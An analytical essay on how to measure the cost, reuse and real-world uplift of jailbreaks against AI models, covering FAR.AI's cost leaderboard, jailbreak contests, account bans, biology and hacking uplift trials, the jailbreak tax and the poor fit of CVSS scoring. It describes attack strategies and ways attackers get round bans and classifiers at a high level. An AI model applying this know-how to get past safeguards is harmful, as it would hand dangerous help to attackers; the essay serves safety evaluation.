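FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500.

Running every combination on all 360 test requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI eliminated candidates in three rounds, separately for each model and domain. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain. The last column shows FAR.AI's spending on the random search per universal jailbreak found, or a lower bound where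 it found none.

| Model (July 2026) | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Finding a jailbreak therefore cost less than $300 for two of the four models, averaged over many finds, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to someone who tests combinations one at a time, drops the weak ones after a quick check, and then tests a promising one on about a hundred requests. This attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the quick check, the attacker would pay up to $954 for Grok 4.5 and up to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under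 every method, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

The prices also don't show differences between domains. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain, which is hard to reconcile with the technical results.

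The $14,000 for the two stronger models is a statistical lower bound. If n random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of all such combinations work. After 1,000 failures, that is at most about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average. The technical report gives the same bound of $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests it mainly reflects how many combinations FAR.AI tested. The adaptive attacks that the leaderboard leaves out might be cheaper.

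These prices cover only the fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to build a similar one or do the same work by hand. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. According to the launch post, the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

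### Skill and expert time

The leaderboard also gives some idea of how much skill helps. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, because the expert's combinations nearly always did well in the domains where the random ones did. On the two stronger models, neither set included any universal jailbreaks. However, the comparison covers only one red-teamer, who worked with fixed building blocks.

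Success in public jailbreak competitions is unevenly distributed. In November 2026, 4,508 people took part in a twelve-day contest run by Gray Swan, sending 5.7 million messages to 26 anonymous models. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had been equally likely to succeed, a participant who sent a hundred would have had a 94% chance of breaking at least one model. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but 74% of them never broke a model. The other 1,179 averaged 133 breaks each.

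Some of those who failed may have given up after a few messages, so persistence could explain part of the gap. The 2.8% average still doesn't represent the typical participant or the best ones. It also combines very different models, with success rates ranging from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

For the best-protected models, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may be the most informative measure. AISI reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing with most of the leading developers, Davies also reports that better safeguards have made the work much harder.

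Safeguards that professional jailbreakers can break in several hours may still protect against beginners, who might need months or never succeed. The reported time would be more informative if testers also stated how many people worked on the problem, what they already knew about the safeguards, and how many attempts failed.

### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

All of the effort described so far goes into finding a jailbreak. Once someone has a working technique, using it again may take almost no effort or money. Suppose a team spends $20,000 to find a universal jailbreak that consists of a fixed piece of text, and each use costs ten cents in fees. The team spends $20,010 in total to get a hundred answers. Anyone else who gets hold of the text pays $10 for the same hundred answers and only needs to know how to paste it in.

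This is why the large effort a skilled tester spends may be a poor guide to the effort a later attacker will need. FAR.AI's tests include two examples of easy reuse. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any changes. Whoever first wrote it may have worked on it for weeks, but using it on the new model took no further discovery work. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short text to each request.

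Some techniques are harder to copy. If a technique needs a new search for each request, someone copying it saves the work of inventing it but still has to run every search. And if a jailbreak depends on an expert reading each answer and deciding what to write next, someone copying it would need much of the same expertise.

Techniques can also partly carry over from one model to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues computed attack texts on an open model, then tried them on a different model that they treated as closed. The texts worked on 15% of the requests, and further computation on the first model eventually stopped helping. That success rate, for almost no extra work, may be enough for an attacker who wants any one of many outputs, but an attacker who needs a particular answer would be more likely to fail.

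Developers' fixes make published jailbreaks harder to reuse. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. The underlying ideas often still worked in a new form. So an attacker who copies a famous prompt word for word may fail, while one with moderate skill who understands why it used to work may get a rewritten version to work within a day.

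The effort needed to find a jailbreak matters again after the developer blocks one. If finding a new universal jailbreak costs $58, blocking one achieves very little, because the attacker can soon find another. If it takes an expert team several weeks, each repair protects the developer for weeks, at least against people who rely on that team's work. The variety of known jailbreaks also matters, because one repair may stop ten variations on a single idea, whereas unrelated jailbreaks each need their own. FAR.AI's cost estimates for a one-at-a-time attacker therefore count each near-duplicate as less than a full jailbreak.

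A third-party report should therefore state how much effort the testers spent finding the technique and how much effort someone else would need to use it from the write-up. The testers can easily measure the second by giving their notes to a colleague who had no part in the work and timing how long the colleague takes to get the first usable answer.

### Bans and rate limits

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N lets the attacker go on trying forever at the same odds. A developer that bans accounts can prevent this. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to a ban with probability d. Every try then ends in a success, a ban or another try, and the chance of succeeding before the ban is

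p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, this is about 17%. An attacker who would eventually have succeeded without bans now needs about six accounts on average, so the effort required for a success depends more on how hard it is to open a new account than on the price of a query.

Bans can reverse the ranking of two attacks. A quieter attack might work on only 0.5% of tries but lead to a ban after just 0.2% of failures. Its chance of success on one account would be about 72%, higher than the other attack's, although its ASR is half as high. A tester whose account is exempt from bans would rank the two attacks in the wrong order for a real attacker.

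Rate limits don't change the odds that each try succeeds, but they slow the attacker down. At 50 tries a day, a thousand tries take 20 days, and the developer may fix the flaw in the meantime. SABER's predictions for a thousand tries therefore apply better to an attacker who can send them all at once, perhaps from many accounts, than to one who has to wait.

Independence can fail in the attacker's favour too. People learn from refusals, so their fiftieth try may be much better than their first, and the formula then underestimates their chance of success. But sending exactly the same prompt to a model with little randomness mostly produces the same refusal, so a hundred such tries are hardly more likely to succeed than one.

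Account bans hinder the search for a jailbreak more than the use of a known one. An attacker searching for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 by FAR.AI's random method would have to screen at least 333 combinations on average, with eight harmful requests each. That is nearly 2,700 requests in a single domain, any of which could get the account closed. An attacker who already has a working technique, copied from someone else or developed on an open model run locally, may need only a handful of requests.

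## Uplift: what the output adds to what attackers already have

An attacker with a working jailbreak gains only as much as the model's answers add to what they could do without it. Researchers call this gain uplift. For a particular attacker and a particular harm, it is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(harm with the jailbroken model) − P(harm with the best alternative)

The baseline is the best alternative the attacker would otherwise have used, such as textbooks, a search engine or another model. If the attacker has a 3% chance of success with the jailbroken model and a 2% chance without it, the uplift is one percentage point, however complete the model's instructions are. Both probabilities also need a time limit, because an attacker who would have succeeded in two years and now succeeds in two months gets no uplift over ten years but a great deal over six months.

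Studies often report uplift as a ratio, which can be misleading without the baseline success rate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 1% would succeed with only the internet, 4.5% would succeed with the model, an uplift of 3.5 percentage points. If 30% would succeed with only the internet, 67% would succeed with the model, an uplift of 37 points.

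### Alarming answers, capable models and different users

An alarming answer can give an attacker almost no uplift. For example, a chatbot's working exploit for Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, adds little because public exploits have circulated since 2021. An accurate explanation of why an experiment keeps failing may look like homework help, but it could be the one thing a struggling attacker couldn't find elsewhere.

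Uplift also differs from a model's raw capability. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had a week's access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with the biological content filter turned off. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of expert-level knowledge. Those tests measure what the model can answer when a specialist has written the question. Someone who doesn't know what to ask, or has no laboratory, may get no closer to a weapon.

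CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. AI can supply some of the missing ones, such as code, plans or help with troubleshooting, but not enriched uranium. The same answer may therefore be useless to a novice who lacks most of the other resources, redundant for a specialist who already knows it, and valuable to a trained biologist from a neighbouring field.

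Developers set separate thresholds for these users. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If a jailbreak report mentions only "weapons information", readers can't tell which kind of help the model gave.

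Experts can also make a model look more useful than it is. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts try to plan a catastrophic attack with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. They rated the plan's feasibility and the model's uplift on separate scales. Anthropic based its judgement mainly on uplift, because experts can devise credible plans without the model. Most of the experts produced a plan with only narrow gaps, but none rated the uplift 4 out of 4, and the median rating was 2, which means that the model saved an expert meaningful time.

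### Choosing the baseline

Uplift depends as much on the attacker's alternatives as on the model. Suppose an attacker has a 9% chance of success with a jailbroken model. The table shows the uplift over three baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Uplift from the jailbroken model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine and textbooks | 2% | 7 points |
| Open-weight model | 6% | 3 points |
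| Another company's model, also jailbroken | 8.5% | 0.5 points |

The jailbreak and its output are the same in every row. A reporter can make the finding look serious by comparing the model with a search engine, and a developer can make it look trivial by comparing the model with a rival's.

Published assessments measure uplift against different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates how much AI raises the risk compared with a world in which attackers make little or no use of it. Anthropic measured the uplift from Mythos Preview against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. Neither baseline describes what an attacker could use today.

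For hacking, open-weight models have become a strong alternative to jailbroken closed models. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones. That puts it four to seven months behind the best closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

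The gap can still matter for difficult attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a more recent open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Jailbreaking a better-protected model may therefore add little for an attacker who needs only the early steps, but a lot for one who needs the whole sequence.

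A rival's commercial model counts as an alternative only if the attacker can get it to help. OpenAI has broadly deployed GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rates "Critical" in cyber capability (OpenAI, 2026). But GPT-6 Astra also has safeguards, and if an expert team needs weeks to jailbreak it, most attackers can't use it as a substitute for a model that anyone can jailbreak in an afternoon. Similarly, an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware is a realistic alternative for a well-funded criminal group, but perhaps not for a teenager with a laptop.

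### "Other models can do it too"

Developers often answer a jailbreak report by saying that other models would have given the same help. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after replicating a disputed Fable 5 finding on weaker models. If the claim is true, this one jailbreak doesn't make attackers more dangerous, because they could get the same result without Fable 5.

If every developer uses the argument, none of them counts the risk that their models add together. Suppose four companies each have a model that a particular attacker can jailbreak, and any one of them would raise the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 9%. If one company fixes its model, the attacker switches to another and still has a 9% chance, so each company can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds nothing. But if all four fixed their models, the chance would fall to 2%, so together the jailbreaks add seven percentage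 points.

The argument also lets risk increase gradually. If each new model gives attackers one percentage point more than the best existing alternative, eight successive releases add eight points. Each developer can say its release made little difference, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

A developer might reply that acting alone would only send its customers to less careful competitors. This may well be true, but it supports a common standard for all developers, not the conclusion that nobody is responsible. Even if one company's fix achieves nothing alone, the companies still need it to bring the chance down to 2% together.

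Another reply is to fix the baseline in the past, as Anthropic did by comparing against tools available in 2023. A competitor's release then can't make a model look safer, and small increases in uplift add up over time. But a fixed baseline gradually stops reflecting what attackers can actually use. A jailbreak may appear to provide enormous uplift over 2023 tools even if a free download now gives the same help, and in that case the measured uplift would be a poor reason to treat the jailbreak as an emergency.

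The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding how urgently to respond to one finding should compare the model with today's alternatives, including open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Someone deciding which abilities companies should make widely available should compare it with a world without any of these models. A report can easily give both comparisons.

The claim that other models can do the same thing needs evidence, even for a single finding. A weaker model that reproduces one output from a jailbreak report may not be able to help with the rest of an attack. It may also have needed hints that the original model did not, such as where to look for a software flaw. A fair comparison would give both models the same whole task and the same sort of user, and count the effort needed to get past each model's safeguards.

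Uplift also depends on timing. If open-weight models will match a closed model in six months, a jailbreak of the closed model gives attackers a six-month head start. For a software flaw that defenders could repair in that time, that head start may be most of the danger.

### The jailbreak tax

The comparison so far leaves out the jailbreak tax, which is how much worse a jailbroken model can perform than the same model without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it on Llama and Claude models in *The Jailbreak Tax*.

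"The Jailbreak Tax" tests jailbreaks on harmless questions with known answers, because checking answers to truly harmful questions takes expertise and the researchers had no unrestricted model for comparison. They first had to make models refuse the harmless questions. In some tests they instructed or retrained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics. In others they reworded school mathematics problems to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused because of its own safety training. To check that the odd wording didn't itself cause wrong answers, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

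They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not inflate the tax. If a model normally gets 80% right and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied enormously between attacks. On school mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally got 94% right. An attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request had a tax of 91%, which left accuracy at roughly 8%. Other attacks, including retraining the model to stop refusing, barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. There was no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and the size of its tax.

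In one example, the model had to work out how much more one worker earned than another after 20 shipments. It correctly answered 20 kilograms when the cargo was harmless. When the cargo was drugs, it refused. After a jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation but the wrong answer, 7 kilograms.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by contrast, found that the tax was lower for more capable Claude models, falling from an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting.

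The choice of jailbreaks may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study disguise the request with a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. None of the 28 uses another model to rewrite the question, which was the method that degraded answers the most in the earlier study. Rewriting can lose information before the question reaches the target model, and a more capable target cannot recover it. The Claude study also used the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker might.

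Its most worrying figures are for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Some complicated ciphers also got past the classifiers fairly often, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which the model carries out a series of actions, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. All the accuracy figures come from harmless questions, so applying them to harmful ones assumes a similar loss.

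A small jailbreak tax can still cancel the uplift if the alternative is nearly as good. Suppose a closed model normally answers 80% of an attacker's questions correctly, and a jailbreak reduces that by a tenth, to 72%. An attacker who can get 75% from an open-weight model, after cheap retraining to remove its refusals, is better off with the open one. If the best alternative answers only 40% correctly, the tax hardly matters.

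### Trials in biology

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only the baseline, and compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

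Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of very roughly −9 to +6 points.

The trial therefore rules out a huge effect on completion, but not a smaller one that would still be worrying. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate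 steps.

Models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Written and computer-based trials tend to find much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). These tasks leave out the manual work that most people failed at in the Active Site laboratory. An attacker would need both kinds of skill, so the larger figure measures uplift on only part of the job.

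Some developers have run their own trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one by Anthropic and none by six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. They had either basic internet resources alone or also a version of Claude without safeguards.

Anthropic later asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six people had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures per protocol, each of which would have ruined the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and did significantly better than the internet group. But nobody produced a complete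 protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The groups were small, and Anthropic gives no confidence intervals in its discussion of the results.

The clearest sign of uplift to experts comes from a defensive task. For its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and asked each pair to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three biologists were experts on plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three plant-disease teams. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The test had only six teams and no comparison group working without AI, so the result is only suggestive, but it is evidence that a strong model can make up for missing specialist knowledge in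 highly trained people.

### Trials in hacking

Hacking is easier to test realistically because the whole attack takes place on computers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a trial for AISI in which 157 participants attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Half of them had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

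In RAND's study, AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. RAND describes its uplift estimates as generally not statistically significant, and its summary gives no uncertainty intervals. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices' gains were largest on the first questions, so AI may have helped them get started and keep going more than it helped with the attack itself.

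A month after publishing these results, RAND reported that newer models had surpassed them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code (a program that lets a model run commands on a computer) with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts containing no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

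This wasn't a randomised trial and had no novice participants. But if almost nobody could complete the harder challenges before, and anyone who can install Claude Code now can, the uplift over a search engine on those challenges is close to 100 percentage points. The challenges had no active defenders, so the uplift would be lower against a well-guarded company.

A jailbreak of a newer model may add much less than this, because Sperisen and colleagues got these results from publicly available models with straightforward prompting. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, though nobody has reported its results on RAND's challenges. As these abilities spread, any one jailbreak may add less even though AI's total uplift to hackers grows.

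Hacking competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The teams were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of people who enter with an AI agent.

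### Safeguards in the trials

None of these trials gave participants a jailbroken model and measured what the jailbreak added. The trials used models with different safeguards, so their results apply to jailbreaks in different ways.

In Anthropic's trials, participants mostly used "helpful-only" models, which have no safeguards against harmful requests. The results show roughly the most that these participants could have gained from jailbreaking the same model. A real jailbreak would probably have helped them less, because it can degrade the model's answers, fail on some requests and get the user banned. Attackers with more time, money or skill with models than the participants could gain more.

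For the Active Site trial, the companies turned off their safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues don't say that the models had lost their trained refusals, so participants may have had a little less help than a perfect jailbreak would provide. Still, novices gained little from the models without classifiers, so a jailbreak that got past those classifiers would probably not have helped them much more. This conclusion applies to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

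Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. Their results therefore reflect the help they got from models with safeguards, and a jailbreak might have given them more. Aguirre and colleagues say that the refusals made participants less efficient, but the trial had no group using models without safeguards, so it can't show how many of the failed attacks would have succeeded without the refusals.

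A better test of a jailbreak would have at least three groups of volunteers, one using the best alternative, one using the normal guarded model, and one using the jailbroken model. The difference in results between the jailbroken model and the best alternative would be the uplift. The difference between the jailbroken and guarded models would show how much harm the safeguards prevent. Even then, the volunteers would differ from real attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that recruiting a representative group for such a study is probably impossible.

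### Checking whether an answer is right

Most people who report jailbreaks can't run a trial, and many can't tell whether the answer they obtained is correct. Experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it stated quantities with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up. The experts could tell which it had done only by working out the quantities again independently.

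Even people with considerable training may miss errors in a model's output. The biologists who wrote virus protocols with Mythos Preview had PhD-level training, 16 hours and good reason to look for mistakes, yet their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures. Several of Anthropic's expert testers thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that this impression might arise partly because errors are harder to recognise outside one's own field. A computer scientist who is impressed by the detail in a jailbroken chemistry answer is much less equipped to spot its errors than those biologists were.

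An AI judge may lack the expertise too, as Nikolić and colleagues point out. Software is a partial exception, because a reporter can run an exploit on their own test machine to see whether it works. Success there doesn't show that the exploit would work against a defended target.

For biology and chemistry, the reporter needs a specialist to check the answer and can't responsibly post it online to ask whether it is right. Even a specialist can't test weapon instructions by following them, which is why the laboratory trials use harmless substitutes. To find out whether the jailbreak made the answer worse, the specialist would also need the same model without safeguards, and developers give few outsiders that access. Anthropic limits direct use of the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Publishing results can also create risks. Before releasing its trial results,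 Active Site had an advisory board with experts in virology, biosecurity and national security assess those risks.

A reporter without such access can still provide some useful evidence. They can test the jailbreak on difficult but harmless questions with known answers and report how much accuracy the model loses. They can put the same questions to a good open-weight model to get a rough idea of whether the jailbroken model still outperforms the free alternative. They can also send the full harmful answer privately to the developer or a government institute, and say publicly that nobody has yet checked whether it is correct.

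## What CVSS measures, and why it fits jailbreaks badly

Giving a jailbreak a severity score is much easier than measuring its uplift. Software security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for about two decades. Scoring a flaw takes about five minutes, according to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 196 professional users. Scoring is quick because CVSS covers only a few technical properties of the flaw, which don't include the harm a jailbreak may cause.

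### From ratings to a score

FIRST, an American non-profit organisation, maintains CVSS. Version 3.1 describes a flaw with eight ratings, called base metrics. Four of them concern how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

- **attack vector:** whether the attacker can work over the internet or has to be closer, up to physically touching the device;
- **attack complexity:** whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control;
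- **privileges required:** what access the attacker needs beforehand;
- **user interaction:** whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file.

Three more rate the impact, as none, low or high, on confidentiality (whether outsiders can read the system's information), integrity (whether they can alter it) and availability (whether the system keeps working). The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component to others under a different security authority.

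Each rating has a fixed weight. If the scope doesn't change, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine the weights like this:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score is the sum of the two results, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope does change, the impact formula is different, the privilege weights are higher, and the total rises by 8%. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical.

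Organisations can then adjust the base score. In the current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the threat metric lowers the score if nobody is known to have attacked the flaw, and lowers it further if no exploit code is public. Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation's systems, where the flawed machine may, for instance, have no internet connection. Both adjustments are optional, and a scorer who skips them gets a score that assumes the worst case. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the base score alone, because it measures severity, not risk.

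### A rude joke and weapon instructions

Suppose a customer with an ordinary account jailbreaks a chatbot. The table gives one reasonable set of v3.1 ratings.

| Metric | Rating | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | The customer reaches the model over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | The prompt works reliably |
| Privileges required | Low | 0.62 | The customer needs an account |
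| User interaction | None | 0.85 | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Unchanged | – | No other computer system suffers |
| Confidentiality | None | 0 | No private data leaks |
| Integrity | Low | 0.22 | The model gives an answer it should have refused |
| Availability | None | 0 | The service keeps running |

Security databases write this as AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84, and impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. The sum is 4.25, which rounds up to a base score of 4.3, in the medium range.

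The jailbreak scores 4.3 whether the model writes a rude joke or usable instructions for a weapon. A scorer could dispute some of the ratings. Under FIRST's guidance for version 4.0, an account people can open for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege, and with no privileges required the v3.1 score is 5.3. With the original privileges rating but a high integrity impact, the score is 6.5. But either change raises the score equally for the joke and the weapon instructions, because the impact metrics cover harm to the attacked system's information and service, not to the weapon's victims.

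CVSS fits better when the attack harms the system itself, as in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email. If those instructions make a hospital's assistant leak patient records, that is a loss of confidentiality as CVSS defines it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses the exploitability metrics to score attacks of this kind on a medical system, with ratings taken from known software flaws.

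The exploitability metrics also leave out much of what makes a jailbreak hard. FIRST tells scorers to assume the attacker knows the flaw perfectly, so the weeks an expert team may need to find a jailbreak don't count. The specification also excludes time and number of attempts from attack complexity. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for attacks that may need several launches because they depend on conditions such as timing, but its two values can't distinguish a prompt that works on every third try from one that works on every thousandth.

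### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaced the scoring formula with a lookup table. FIRST's working group sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared examples from the sets, and the group used their answers to rank all 270. It then divided the ranking into severity bands, such as medium and high, keeping the boundaries consistent with version 3, and spread the sets in each band over the scores available there. To score a flaw, a calculator looks up the score for the most severe combination in the flaw's set and subtracts a little if the flaw is less severe.

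The new version also replaced scope with separate impact ratings for the flawed system and for other systems. It brought human safety into the score through the environmental metrics, where an organisation can record that exploiting a flaw could predictably injure someone. This doesn't solve the problem with weapon instructions, because safety still doesn't count towards the base score. The safety rating also has a single value for everything from one person's major injury to multiple deaths, so an assault and an epidemic could get the same rating. And it suits devices such as insulin pumps, whose failure directly hurts the patient, better than a chatbot whose user would still have to build a weapon and decide to use it.

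SecurityWeek reported that CVSS 3.1 came with a method for industries to add their own metrics, for example on safety or privacy, while keeping the official ones. A jailbreak extension could rate what the output enables, but the official base score in the example would remain 4.3. In July 2026, Anthropic and its partners instead proposed CJS, a separate scale for jailbreaks.

### Fifty-six attacks scored four ways

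The most direct test of CVSS on jailbreaks is in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024), which covers 56 published attacks on language models, eight for each of seven types. Two of the types were jailbreaks, one for attackers who can see the model's internals and one for those who can't. The others included prompt injection, poisoned training data and theft of the model.

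They scored each attack with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD averages five ratings, each out of ten, for factors including damage and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact, each calculated from several factors. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to determine how urgently to act. Expert scoring would have taken months, so they had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity rate every factor, then averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning.

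Mansour Bahar and Wazan report that scores vary very little across the attacks and conclude that many of the factors are unsuitable for language models. For example, all 16 jailbreaks have the same ratings for attack vector (network), confidentiality (low) and availability (none), so three of the eight CVSS metrics don't distinguish them. Under SSVC, six of the eight jailbreaks that use a model's internals fall in the most urgent category.

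The jailbreaks' CVSS scores still range from 5.4 to 8.5, but some of that spread is noise. The models rated the loss of integrity as high for some jailbreaks and as none for others that do much the same thing. The arithmetic is also unreliable, since four attacks have identical ratings but three score 7.5 and one scores 7.1. Recalculating all 16 scores with the v3.1 formula changes four of them, and two of those drop from 7.2 to 5.8, which lowers their severity from high to medium.

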